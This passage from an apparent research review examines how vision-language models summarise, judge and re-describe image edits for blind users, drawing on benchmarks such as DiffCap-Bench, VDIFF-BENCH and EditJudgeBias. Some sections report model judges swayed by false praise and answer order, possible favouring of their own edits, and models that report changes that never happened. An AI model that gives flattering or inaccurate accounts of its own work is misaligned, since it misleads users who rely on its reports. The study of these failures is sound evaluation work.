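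An edit can also damage objects next to it. In an example from Yosef and colleagues, turning a stop sign into a lollipop damaged a truck and a small car nearby. They caught this with a program that recognises objects and gives each a confidence score. If the score for an object at the border of the edited area fell by more than four percentage points, they counted this as an artifact. Combined with a check for objects that had vanished, the method scored 64%, about the same as GPT-4o. The two made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which one was right would have scored 86.8%. Nobody knows that in practice, but the result suggests that a second kind of check can catch errors that a vision-language model misses.

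### How models do in 2026

Those models are all old now, and the best newer ones write much better summaries. Wei and colleagues tested models on 1,075 pairs of pictures, including video frames, advertisements, posters and computer-generated scenes, with an average of 6.25 differences per pair. Three models drafted the list of differences for each pair, and human experts then removed false ones, corrected inaccurate ones and added missing ones.

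Gemini 3 Pro correctly described 77% of the listed differences, and 94% of its scored claims were right. GPT-5.2 described 71% of the differences correctly, and 85% of its claims were right. InternVL3.5-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, described 51% correctly, and 60% of its claims were right.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12% from EditInspector. Many of the differences there were small blemishes left by an editing model, while the pairs in DiffCap-Bench include changes in pose, background and camera angle. Some of the improvement may come from easier material, but probably not most of it.

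The two projects also define "hallucination rate" differently. Yosef and colleagues divide the number of invented differences by the number of differences the model listed, while Wei and colleagues divide it by the number of real differences. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 2.6% by Wei and colleagues' definition. With about six real differences per pair, that is roughly one invented difference in every six summaries. GPT-5.2's rate of 12% would be about three in every four summaries, and InternVL3.5-8B's 63% would be about four in each summary.

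For the best model, omissions have become a bigger problem than invented differences. On average, a Gemini 3 Pro summary leaves out or misdescribes one or two of the six differences.

Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because it was one of the three models that drafted the lists, which made them more likely to include differences it could spot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the three, also scored the answers, which could have introduced bias. Human experts who rated answers to 100 of the pairs ranked six models in almost the same order as the automatic scores did, which supports the ranking more than the exact percentages.

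Accuracy depends a lot on what has changed. On a score that combines completeness and correctness, GPT-5.2 got 89% for backgrounds and 86% for text but only 30% for facial expressions. Gemini 3 Pro got 72% for expressions, its lowest score for any category. So a user who asks a tool to brighten a family portrait may get a reliable report on the new sky but not be told that someone's smile has become a grimace.

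Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help, mainly by reducing hallucinations. Kimi 2.5 described 72% of the differences with or without reasoning, but its hallucination rate fell from 38% to 19% when it reasoned first. The larger version of Qwen3-VL described more differences than the smaller one but also hallucinated more. Wei and colleagues suspect this is because larger models write longer descriptions, which leave more room for both correct details and errors.

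People are still better than models at some of these comparisons. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) compared people's and models' answers to the same questions about pairs of very similar pictures. The models were mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On differences in position, viewpoint and the order of events, even the best model scored more than 30 percentage points below people. Prompting the models to reason step by step, arranging the pictures in a grid or laying one over the other helped only a little. Viewpoint and the order of events rarely matter when checking an edit, but position often does, for instance when someone asks to move a caption away from a face.

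A model can also describe a change without locating it exactly. Mu and colleagues gave models 2,000 pairs of pictures, each with a single change, and asked them to describe the change and draw a box around it in both pictures. Most models couldn't do both accurately, and even the strongest commercial ones struggled. A model that fails may still have described the change correctly, but a wrong box is a problem if a tool uses it to zoom in for a closer check or to direct a sighted helper to the change.

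Their preparations also suggest how often a current editor produces a clean result. They had Google's Nano Banana 2 make about 13,800 edits, each meant to change one thing. An automatic check by a GPT model rejected roughly 12.5% for ignoring the instruction or changing something else. Two human annotators then inspected the rest, and about 15% of those failed because at least one annotator rated them below "excellent". About a quarter of the edits therefore fell short of a strict standard, many of them after passing the automatic check.

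### Changes of content and changes of texture, noise or light

Two summaries with the same overall accuracy can be useful for different kinds of edits. *VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) separates changes in content, such as a moved chair or a missing person, from changes in appearance, such as texture, graininess, overall colour or brightness.

Their test has 1,756 multiple-choice questions on 1,543 pairs of pictures. Each question offers one true difference, two plausible false ones, and the option that there is no difference. The false ones are often close to the truth. In one example, a small bird near the top of the picture has vanished, and a false option is that the birds to the left of a plane have vanished. Multiple-choice answers can be marked without a model. The format also makes the task easier than writing a summary, because the model being tested only has to recognise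 the right answer.

These are the results for six of the eleven models, in percent. Text has its own column, and the column for added or missing objects is part of the content score.

| Model | Content | Added or missing objects | Text | Texture, noise, colour, light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 75.1 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.8 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
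| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 90.0 | 40.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | 44.8 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7 | 52.7 | 66.5 | 16.0 | 48.9 |

Grok 4.3 is nearly as good as GPT-5.4 on content but less than half as good on the look of the picture. It answered 5% of the noise questions and 15% of the texture questions correctly. On most of these questions, it answered that the two pictures were the same. InternVL3.5-8B did this even more often, on about 90% of the texture questions. A model like this would tell Amanda fairly accurately which objects had moved but would usually fail to mention that the photo had become grainy.

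Texture changes can matter to users. Wan and colleagues made most of the texture pairs by smoothing the skin in portrait photos until it looked like plastic, because people had complained that AI editors did this to their faces. Someone who can't see the retouched portrait they are posting might care more about this than about a changed cushion in the background. Gemini 3.1 Pro spotted 88% of the texture changes, so not all current models are weak at detecting them.

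The strongest models do worst on objects that have appeared or disappeared, where the best score was 79.6%, by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many of the image pairs come from surveillance footage and children's spot-the-difference puzzles, where the objects are tiny. A cat in the middle of a living room should be easier to spot, but the result still fits the earlier trouble with removals.

The scores for this category may also overstate how well models compare pictures. Wan and colleagues tested a method that chose answers only by their capital letters and punctuation, without using the pictures. It scored 38% overall, not far above the 33% expected from ruling out "no difference" and guessing. But it scored 61.2% on objects that had appeared or disappeared, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may not have used such clues, but a score of about 60% in this category isn't enough to show that a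 model compared the pictures.

Text is one of the easier categories, but the remaining errors could be serious. Many of these pairs differ by a single letter or digit, or by two swapped neighbouring characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 7% of the text changes even when the right answer was provided. If an edit to another part of Amanda's poster also changed a digit of her phone number and the summary missed it, she wouldn't know that callers had the wrong number.

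### When nothing has changed

Every pair in VDiff-Bench contains a real change, so "no difference" is always the wrong answer. A model that never chose that option would not be penalized. The results therefore can't show how often a model would report a change between two identical pictures.

The other recent tests don't fill this gap. Wei and colleagues filtered out identical pairs, and Mu and colleagues kept only pairs with one clear change. That is reasonable for studying how well models describe differences, but failed edits can produce identical pairs. For example, EditScribe's recolouring leaves pure white objects unchanged, so if a user asks it to turn a pure white bow tie blue, the only correct change summary is that nothing changed.

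There is some reason to worry about what a model would write instead. Yosef and colleagues asked models to "describe all the differences between these two images", which implies that there are some. GPT-4o replied that there were none in only 0.3% of cases, while Gemini 1.5 did so in 24%. Nearly all the edits had changed something, so GPT-4o was usually right to report a difference. But the gap suggests that the models differ in how readily they report no change, and a model that hardly ever does so might well find something to say about the bow tie.

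A developer could measure how often a model reports changes that didn't happen by repeatedly giving it the same picture twice and counting the changes it reports. After an edit, a program can compare the pixels of the before and after pictures and detect an exact copy before a model describes the result.

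## The model's verdict on whether the edit succeeded

A verdict is the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether the edit worked, sometimes with reasons. With only a change summary, Amanda has to make that judgment herself.

### One word for several questions

The four questions about an edit are whether it changed anything, made the requested change, caused side effects, and achieved its purpose. A verdict can be right about one and wrong about another. If the model reports only "successful", the user can't tell which questions the verdict covers.

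In one task in the EditScribe study, participants blurred a person in a photo and rated their confidence that the edit had succeeded on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.6, but one man gave a 2. He told Chang and colleagues that the feedback mentioned a blurred face, but "I expected it to blur out the entire body". EditScribe blurs the whole outlined object, so the body may well have been blurred too, or the outline may have covered only the face. A verdict of success would fit either case if the model interpreted the goal as hiding the person's identity.

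The photographer in the study had a different complaint. He accepted that the tool had done what he asked, "but maybe not the intent". The model judged the edit against his instruction, so even a correct verdict couldn't show whether the edit matched his intent.

A developer can make a verdict more precise by writing down what counts as success. To test ways of protecting photos from unwanted AI editing, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, told Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to answer yes only if the requested change was present and correct, nothing else important had changed, every person or object kept its identity, and the picture had no major defects. They did not ask it to judge whether the edit served its purpose.

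People applying the same four criteria still disagreed. Five raters each assessed 300 outputs, and pairs of raters agreed on 82% of them on average. For ordinary edits, made from unprotected photos, agreement was 75% with the editor FLUX.2 and 63% with FIBO-Edit, another editor. Many edits are close calls, and users can't tell that from a model's "yes".

Gemini's verdict matched the majority of the raters on 87% of the 300 outputs. That figure overstates how well it judges ordinary edits, because most of the outputs came from photos that the researchers had altered to make editors fail, and a ruined picture is easy to recognise. On the 30 ordinary FLUX.2 edits, Gemini matched the majority on 21, while random verdicts with the same share of yeses would have matched on about 19. On the 30 ordinary FIBO-Edit edits, it matched on 24, compared with about 15 by chance. With so few edits, the difference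 between the two editors may not mean much, but together the results suggest that a good current model agrees with the majority on about three in four ordinary edits, where people themselves often disagree.

Asking about each criterion separately didn't reliably improve the overall verdict. Gemini's agreement with the majority rose slightly, to 88.7%, but agreement for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, fell from 72% to 57%. An edit counted as failed if the model found any of four faults, so a model that raises false alarms has four chances to reject a good edit. Separate answers would still be more useful to Amanda than a single word, since she would know which fault to ask about.

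### Why trust a verdict at all?

A reasonable argument for trusting verdicts is that recognising a good edit is easier than making one. Most people couldn't paint a cat out of a photo, but they can see whether the cat is still there. So a tool could be mediocre at editing but good at judging edits, and its verdicts would catch many of its own mistakes. A model giving a verdict can also see the pictures, unlike one writing an action report.

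Both parts of this argument are partly true, and both fail in cases that matter for checking edits.

### Is recognising easier than making?

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) compares how well unified models, which both interpret and produce images, do at each task. Each model answered questions about a picture and then produced a new picture from a matching caption. A separate judge answered the same questions about the new picture. Every model did better at answering than at producing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% on answers and 88% on pictures, and GPT-5.2 scored 99% and 86%.

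*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 646 questions that could be answered either in words or with a picture. In one kind of question, the model might see three ducks and two birds and have to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. Models usually did better in words. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered 95% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in words and 63% in pictures.

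The order sometimes reversed on questions about following instructions, which ask the model to describe or carry out changes to an image and so come closest to editing:

| Model | Right in words | Right in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 73% | 78% |
| Bagel | 59% | 76% |
| OmniGen2 | 10% | 56% |

Gemini did only slightly better with pictures than with descriptions, but its results often differed between the two on the same question. It got 65% of these questions right both ways, and on about another 13% it produced the right picture but the wrong description. The other eight models did better with descriptions, as is usual. No model had to judge a finished edit, so these results are evidence about the premise but don't measure how accurate such verdicts are.

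Finding a fault is also harder than answering a question about one. In another part of Unison, models received a picture with a caption that didn't match it and had to identify the mismatches. GPT-5.2 scored 69 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 65. Bagel scored 7, although it had answered 96% of the ordinary questions correctly. A model can be very good at answering "Is there an orange cat?" and poor at answering "Is anything wrong here?", but it needs to answer the second kind of question to check an edit for side effects.

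### Does having the pictures help?

A model that can see the edited photo may still be poor at judging whether the edit succeeded. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 sets of two to four edits of the same photo, and five professional retouchers marked which edits were usable. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged each edit using a pass/fail prompt. In sets with at least one usable edit, the model's top choice was usable 72% of the time. For changes to light and tone, the figure was 54%, against 49% for picking at random. A crude similarity score that favours the edit closest to the original did better on light and tone, because the right edit usually changes the photo only a little.

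Showing the model all the candidates at once raised its overall score only to 74%, and made it worse at judging light and tone. The score reached 81% when the researchers also supplied close-ups and measurements, such as how much the brightness had changed. So the pictures already contained some of the information the model needed, but it had missed it. These figures measure how well the model chose among several edits, whereas Amanda needs to know whether her one edit is good enough.

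*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested whether models notice when an edit has been undone. The researchers took edited pictures and changed the edited area back towards the original, partly or completely. Models were given the original picture, the instruction, and the edited picture before and after this change, and had to say whether the change had affected the edit. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught around nine in ten of the complete reversals and about half of those that went a quarter of the way. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught about 3% of the complete reversals, although it noticed most cases in which the researchers had blurred the area instead. A developer who uses a cheap model for verdicts could end up with a judge that hardly ever notices a missing edit, which should be the easiest failure to catch.

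### What moves a verdict besides the edit

Those reversals were a preliminary check for Huang and colleagues' main experiment, EditJudgeBias, which tests whether a judge's ratings change when the quality of the edit stays the same.

The test has 1,196 edits from published collections and 13 cues, alterations meant to be irrelevant to the edit's quality. Some cues change only the text the judge receives, for example by adding that earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly or by naming the model that made the edit. Others change the picture slightly, with a watermark, a black border, slight brightening, a red box around the edited area or a small unrelated sticker. One cue swaps the order in which the judge sees two edits. Five judges rated each edit from 1 to 10 on following the instruction, on quality and on preserving details.

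Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a rating can change even when a cue has no effect. Huang and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of noise for each judge. They re-saved the picture as a high-quality JPEG, which makes no meaningful difference to it, and recorded how much the ratings changed. They also asked each judge about 200 unaltered edits a second time. They counted a cue as having an effect beyond noise only if the low end of its estimated effect was larger than both noise measurements.

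These results are for the instruction-following rating, in points out of ten. VIEScore is an older set of judging instructions, run here on GPT-4o.

| Judge | Typical change after re-saving the picture | Typical change when asked again | Average shift after false praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.24 |
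| VIEScore | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.45 |

Gemini's rating typically moved by more than a point when nothing relevant had changed, so a user who got a 6 could easily have got an 8 by asking again. This noise mostly cancels out over hundreds of edits. The false praise had a smaller effect, but it consistently raised the average, by between 0.2 and 0.7 points for every judge on all three ratings.

Across all the judges and all but one of the cues, somewhat more than half of the effects on quality and detail were larger than the noise, and so were half of the effects on following the instruction. The exception was a magnified inset of the edited area, left out because the researchers weren't sure it was harmless. Extra colour saturation never had an effect larger than the noise. The sticker had a larger effect than any change to the whole picture, although it covered at most 4% of the frame.

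The sticker result may partly reflect a fair penalty, though. If someone asks a tool to remove a cat and gets back a photo with a sticker on it, the sticker is an unwanted side effect, and a judge should probably lower its rating for preserving details. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks concentrated on the requested edit and can't fully separate bias from a fair penalty of this kind. The judges also took 0.6 to 1.0 points off the rating for following the instruction, which is harder to defend because the cat was still removed.

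Cues that don't alter the pictures avoid this problem. When judges had to choose the better of two edits, swapping which came first reversed up to 60.9% of decisions, the figure for Qwen3.5 Plus. Repeating the same question unchanged reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the noisiest judge on ratings, was the steadiest here and kept its preference in about 90% of swaps, while GPT-5.5 kept it in about 85%. *BlenderGym* (2025), a test of 3D editing, reports a similar effect in an earlier generation of models, some of which kept choosing the second candidate whichever one it was.

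A false claim that 90% of people preferred one of the edits also changed the judges' choices. All five judges agreed with people less often when the claim favoured the edit people had actually rejected, and more often when it favoured the edit people had preferred. A developer who measured only agreement with people could get a good or a bad result from the same judge, depending on which edit the claim favoured.

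The 60.9% doesn't apply to the verdict Amanda reads, because a yes/no verdict on a single edit has no order to swap. It could still affect her indirectly, because some tools, including EditAgent, make several versions, have a judge pick one, and tell the user only about that version.

### When the judge also made the edit

All five judges in EditJudgeBias rated other systems' edits, whereas in an editing tool the judge may be the model that made the edit or the chat model that sent the instruction for it.

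A model judging its own edit may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues list this among the known biases of models that judge text, citing *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). They also cite 2026 work by Koyama and colleagues on "model preference bias" in models that judge text about images. Both papers concern written output, and the effect may not be as strong for edited photos. A model may favour its own sentences because they resemble what it would write anyway. That explanation applies less to a chat model that hands the edit to a separate image model, because the chat model didn't produce the pixels. A unified model, which generates the image itself, might be more susceptible.

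EditJudgeBias found that telling the judges which model had made an edit moved the average rating by less than 0.2 points in 14 of the 15 combinations of judge and rating. This suggests that a label alone doesn't matter much when it names another editor, but a judge might react differently if told that the edit was its own.

Even a model that doesn't favour its own work can make the same mistake when editing and when checking the edit, and this problem seems at least as serious as favouritism. For example, a tool that removed Elsa because it mistook her for the orange cat could misidentify her again when it checked the result, as Gemini could have done in DreamRealm.

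The judge may also see its own earlier messages, so it may read a claim of success, such as "I've removed the orange cat", before it looks at the picture. In EditJudgeBias, false praise from imaginary reviewers raised every judge's ratings. A model's own claim could plausibly do the same, but the experiment didn't test that.

Some evidence suggests that a model that made an edit may not know much of use about it that an outside judge doesn't. Wang and colleagues retrained three unified models to replace one thing with another, such as a microwave oven with a rice cooker. When they trained only the models' answers or only their pictures, the other often barely changed. Such a model apparently can't use everything it has learned for making images when it answers questions about them. But the experiment concerned general knowledge in fairly small open models, and a memory of how one particular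 edit went could behave differently.

In a second Unison task, the models did judge their own edits. Each model edited a picture, decided whether the result satisfied the instruction, and if not, wrote a correction and tried again, for up to five rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's final edits scored 77 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's scored 71. When a final edit was still flawed, the model had either run out of rounds or approved it. Liu and colleagues don't separate these two cases in the scores, so the results don't show how often a model approves its own bad edit, which is what a user would most want to know.

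A mistaken "no" can also do harm, because the tool may then edit a picture that was fine. Xu and colleagues used the same editor and the same judge to compare two ways of acting on the judge's feedback. One kept editing the latest result, and the other went back to the original photo for each new attempt. Professional editors preferred the fresh attempts in 102 of 144 cases and the repeated edits in 28, with 14 ties. Small errors can build up when a tool keeps correcting its own output, so if Amanda's tool offers to "fix" an edit, she may be better off undoing it and starting again.

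### Does the instruction lead the judge?

A model judging an edit needs the instruction to tell a successful edit from an unwanted one. But the instruction also describes what success would look like, so if the picture is ambiguous, the model could simply restate the request in the past tense, as in an action report. This would do the most damage where the visual evidence is weakest, such as with a small object or a faint change in colour.

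The cleanest test would show the same judge the same pictures with and without the instruction, then compare what it reports about the contested object. Several results provide less direct evidence, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

Scores in *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) are consistent with the worry that a model judge tends to see the requested change. Three people and a model rated 100 edits using the same written criteria. For carrying out the instruction, the model gave an average of 3.43 out of 4 and the people gave 2.84. For preserving the rest of the picture, the model was stricter, giving 2.26 out of 3 against the people's 2.73. A judge that tended to see the requested change would score generously on the first measure but not the second. A judge that overlooked clumsy work would do the same, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

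One cue in EditJudgeBias was a white bar on the picture with the word "Edited:" and the instruction, in effect announcing the edit as done. It raised the instruction-following rating by 0.39 points for VIEScore, the judge based on the old GPT-4o, and by 0.19 for Gemini. It made no difference for GPT-5.5 and hardly any for Kimi. The judges had the instruction in every condition, so these changes reflect the effect of repeating it as a claim that the edit had been made, not the effect of knowing it.

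More detail about the request can also make a judge harsher. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), a study that used edited images to predict when robots would fail, had Gemini 1.5 Pro screen the edits. When given the full editing prompt, the model could become "overly critical" and reject many acceptable edits, so the researchers gave it a short version. They give no figures for this effect. A long prompt contains more details for a judge to find missing, which may outweigh any tendency to see what it was told to expect.

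Grebe and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini, even more information, including a description of the intended result. It still approved a smaller share of the ordinary edits than people did in six of eight comparisons. Under their prompt, partial fulfilment counted as a "no" and any failed condition meant failure. The older judges that Yosef and colleagues tested mostly accepted inaccurate edits. Part of the difference may be that the newer model is better, but the strict instructions probably helped. Whoever writes the prompt can make the judge lenient or strict, and the user normally never sees that prompt.

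Another way to limit the problem is to ask the model about the result without showing it the instruction, as the blind check in DreamRealm does. A question like "How many cats are there, and what colour are they?" doesn't reveal which answer would count as success. Amanda would have to compare the answer with her request herself, and the question would have to cover what she asked for.

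## Fresh descriptions and follow-up questions

A re-description only has to cover what is in the edited picture. EditScribe produces one by giving GPT-4V the edited image and the same prompt it used for the original photo. GPT-4V doesn't receive the edit request, so if the orange cat is still there, the model can't report that it was removed by simply repeating the request.

Leaving the request out matters because text next to a picture can change how a model describes the picture. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked for the content of either the picture or the caption. Models often favoured one source regardless of which they were asked about, with some favouring the picture and others the caption. *Words or Vision*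 (2025) found a more general preference for text, which it calls "blind faith in text". This preference was stronger when the text came before the picture, and using a larger language model reduced it only slightly.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers a less alarming explanation. The researchers separately garbled the text and blurred the picture, and the model's preference shifted as each became less reliable. They could predict its choice fairly well from how strongly the text alone and the picture alone supported each answer. So models followed the text largely because it was the stronger evidence, and bias increased or reduced the effect. Similarly, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models stop correcting a wrong object count in the prompt as the number of objects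 in the picture rises.

None of these experiments used edit instructions, but they suggest that leaving out the instruction helps most when the user is checking something small, faint or numerous, because the picture is weak evidence for such details. Amanda could do this with an ordinary chat tool by uploading the edited photo to a new conversation and asking for a description. Asking in the old conversation may not work as well, since the model might still receive her edit request along with the photo.

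Even so, a model can sometimes infer that an image has been edited. After one EditScribe participant blurred a framed portrait, the new object list described the portrait's features as nondescript "due to blurring for privacy", though he had never mentioned privacy. GPT-4V had apparently detected the blur and supplied a reason for it.

### When the words change and the picture doesn't

A re-description may not mention the edited detail. "A white cat with a red bow tie sits on a living-room floor" is true whether or not the cat has lost an ear. Studies that count only false statements don't penalize such omissions. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, had 20 blind and low-vision people use a description app in daily life for two weeks in late 2024. The app, based on GPT-4o, described each photo in one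 sentence, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained nothing invented. A one-sentence description can meet that standard and still leave out nearly everything in the photo.

The wording of a description can also change when the picture hasn't. In one EditScribe task, participants brightened a white dog. The change summary and the verdict both confirmed the edit, but the new object list sometimes described the dog as "cream-colored". One participant rated his confidence 5 out of 7 and said, "I am not sure if cream is brighter than white." Another wondered whether brightening naturally turns white into cream.

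Brightening a photo in EditScribe doesn't make fur look more cream, because the tool adds the same amount to all three colour values of a pixel. Suppose a patch of slightly yellowish fur has red, green and blue values of 200, 190 and 170. Adding 30 gives 230, 220 and 200. The gap between the highest and lowest values is still 30, but it has shrunk from 15% of the highest value to 13%, so the fur is paler and a little less cream. Either the dog already had a cream tint when the earlier description called it white, or GPT-4V just chose a different word.

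The bow tie in the missing-cat task caused more confusion. One participant tried twice to change it from red to blue. The object list first included a red bow tie with a bell, then a blue one with "a button or ornament", then a blue one with polka dots. The colour had changed as he asked, but changing an object's hue doesn't add dots, and any white dots would have stayed white. So if the dots were real, they were probably there from the start. He considered this, saying "I don't know if these were there", though he also felt that the system was making its own decisions. He could have settled it by asking whether the tie in the original photo had dots.

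Changes in wording can also make it hard to tell whether an edit had any effect. After one edit, the verdict was that the visual difference was "indiscernible", but the object list described a towel as gray instead of dark. The towel may have become lighter, or GPT-4V may have described the same towel differently. Another participant heard a container described once as teal and once as greenish gray, and he believed it was the same container.

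A developer could measure this variation by having the model describe the same unedited photo many times. If the dog is white in seven descriptions and cream in three, a switch from white to cream after an edit is weak evidence that the edit changed the dog's color. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* extends the idea to descriptions from several models.

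### From text to image and back

Developers can also use fresh descriptions of a picture in an automatic test called a round-trip check. A model makes a picture from a text prompt, the same model or another one describes the picture, and a program compares that description with the prompt.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) created UniCycle, a round-trip test for models that both produce and interpret images. It uses questions instead of a free description. Each of its 1,401 prompts comes with questions about what the picture should contain, for a total of 2,968. The model produces the picture, then uses it to answer each question separately. A different language model, which is not given the picture, compares the answers with the prompt and reference answers.

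UniCycle gives two scores:

soft score = the share of a prompt's questions answered correctly, averaged over all prompts

hard score = the share of prompts with every question answered correctly

If a prompt has three questions and the model gets two right, it earns two thirds of a point towards the soft score and nothing towards the hard score. Questions about written words can also earn partial credit towards the soft score. The best of the five models tested, which Han and colleagues had trained themselves, had a soft score of 66.6% and a hard score of 46.5%, so more than half of its round trips contained at least one error.

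A failed round trip doesn't show where the problem is, and a successful one doesn't show that the picture is right. One of Han and colleagues' example prompts asks for seven frogs on a lake. Suppose the question is how many frogs there are:

| Frogs in the picture | Model's answer | Round trip | Is the picture right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | passes | yes |
| 7 | 6 | fails | yes |
| 8 | 8 | fails | no |
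| 8 | 7 | passes | no |

In the last row, the model made one mistake when drawing and another when counting, and they cancelled out. This may not be a rare coincidence, since a model that can't reliably tell seven frogs from eight could easily confuse them in both tasks.

A round trip can also pass because none of the questions cover the fault. If a picture correctly shows seven frogs but one has five legs, a question about the number of frogs won't reveal the extra leg. UniCycle takes its questions from the prompt, so a version for edits that took them from the instruction would include questions about the orange cat but none about Elsa's ears.

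The comparison can fail even when the picture and the answer are both acceptable. Han and colleagues give the example of a prompt that places an object on the left and a picture that shows it in front and to the left. A model might reasonably answer "in front", but that doesn't match "left", and the language model making the comparison can't see the picture. Han and colleagues therefore made the spatial questions multiple-choice. Amanda could have the same problem if she asked for her phone number on the right and the tool described it as near the bottom.

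### Asking about one thing at a time

A general description might not mention the patch of floor where Rosa sat, but Amanda can ask about it. After removing a bowl, one EditScribe participant asked how many bowls were in the picture, and another asked whether the picture contained any ceramic material. The ceramic question is better because it could also reveal a leftover piece of rim that a model wouldn't count as a bowl.

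*GenAssist*, an earlier research tool from Huh, Peng and Pavel (2023), writes such questions automatically. It helps blind people choose among the pictures an image generator makes from their prompt. In the main example, a blogger asks for a young chef cooking dinner for his parents and gets four pictures. GPT-4 turns the prompt into four questions: whether there is a chef, how old he is, whether he is cooking, and whether his parents are present. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answers each question for each picture, and GPT-4 summarises the differences. The blogger learns that picture 4 shows a young man instead of a child and that the parents are missing from picture 2.

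This division of work is sensible because the questions are based on the prompt, so they cover what the user asked for, but the model that looks at the pictures receives only the questions. Some of the request still reaches that model, since "How old is the young chef?" implies that the chef is young. "How old is the chef?" would have been a better test.

Huh and colleagues checked 418 answers to questions of this kind and found 92.8% of them correct. If errors were independent, about 26% of pictures would have at least one wrong answer among their four. BLIP-2 is an old model and a current one would probably do better, but each extra question on any checklist adds another chance of error.

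GenAssist also asks the same questions for every prompt, about things like the setting, objects, lighting, colours and visible flaws. The question about flaws, which a different model called CLIP answered, was the least successful. CLIP flagged only five of 80 generated pictures, and got the type of flaw right in three. A person describing one set of four pictures noticed problems with fingers or clothing in all of them.

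The wording of a question can also produce a false answer. All the participants in the GenAssist study also used a simpler interface for comparison, with a caption, a list of objects and a box for questions. The list for one picture wrongly included a lollipop. When a participant asked where it was, which assumed that it existed, BLIP-2 answered "In the man's mouth." For another picture, GenAssist's summary described a woman as walking, but when the tool asked "Is she dancing?" the answer was yes. The participant suspected that the woman was dancing and a still picture didn't show it well. That may be right, but the question had also suggested the answer.

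Amanda would therefore do better to ask "What animals are in the picture?" than "Is the orange cat gone?" The answer to an open question can leave out something small, though, so a good follow-up would be narrower, such as "What is on the floor to the left of the white cat?"

Even carefully worded questions can get wrong answers. In the two-week study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect, although the initial descriptions almost never contained invented details. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one invented detail. The errors were often subtle, such as a wrong address or 200 mg instead of 100 mg. In another 10.8% of cases, the model declined to answer.

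The contrast makes sense because a model can limit a one-sentence description to what is easy to see, but it must answer a user's question about a particular detail, which may be tiny or blurred. The app also sent the whole chat history with every new question, so an early mistake could have influenced later answers, though the study didn't test this. The study used photos that blind people had taken of their surroundings, and edited pictures might be easier or harder to read. Still, the detail that someone checking an edit most needs to ask about may be one the model reads badly.

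### Questions with known answers

A user can test the model by asking about something they already know. One EditScribe participant doubted that the tool had removed a bowl, so he asked in turn whether the picture contained a bowl, a dog and a man. The model said there was a dog but no bowl or man. He explained that the first question was about the edit and the other two were "just to check whether the AI is reliable". The answers matched what he expected, and he said he would raise his confidence rating for the edit, which had been 4 out of 7.

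The questions about the dog and the man are control questions. The expected answer was yes for the dog and no for the man, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would have got one of them wrong. This is worth checking because Yosef and colleagues found a small model that said yes to nearly every edit. But a model answering at random would still get both right a quarter of the time. With five control questions, it would get them all right only about 3% of the time.

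The controls show that the model could recognise a dog in that picture and didn't claim to see a man. They leave several things untested:

- A dog is large and easy to recognise. A model can spot one and still miss a sliver of bowl at the edge of a table.
- None of the questions concerned the quality of the repair. The bowl could be gone and the table behind it badly smeared.
- The participant is totally blind, so he presumably knew about the dog from EditScribe's earlier descriptions. In that case, the dog question showed that GPT-4V was consistent, but not that it was right.

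Even the question about the man may not have been a reliable control, because the photo seems to have included a framed portrait of a man, which participants blurred in a separate task. "No" could mean that nobody was in the room, that the blurred portrait no longer looked like a man, or that the model had missed the portrait.

A better control question is one that is about as hard as the question that matters and whose answer the user knows from a source other than the tool. To check for traces of the bowl, the participant could have asked about a small object that someone had told him was on the same table. To check that the tool had added her phone number correctly, Amanda could first ask the model to read a line of similar text that she had typed herself. In Chang and colleagues' scenario, she brightens the cat, Elsa, and then asks what colour it is. The model answers "Cream or white",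 which is a good control because she can compare it with the matching description from her friends, who have seen Elsa.

Follow-up questions also take time, and few people would go through a long exchange for every edit. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using the description app Be My AI, the app's answers were more than ten times as long as what users typed, and some conversations ran to 21 turns.

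### Features nobody asks about

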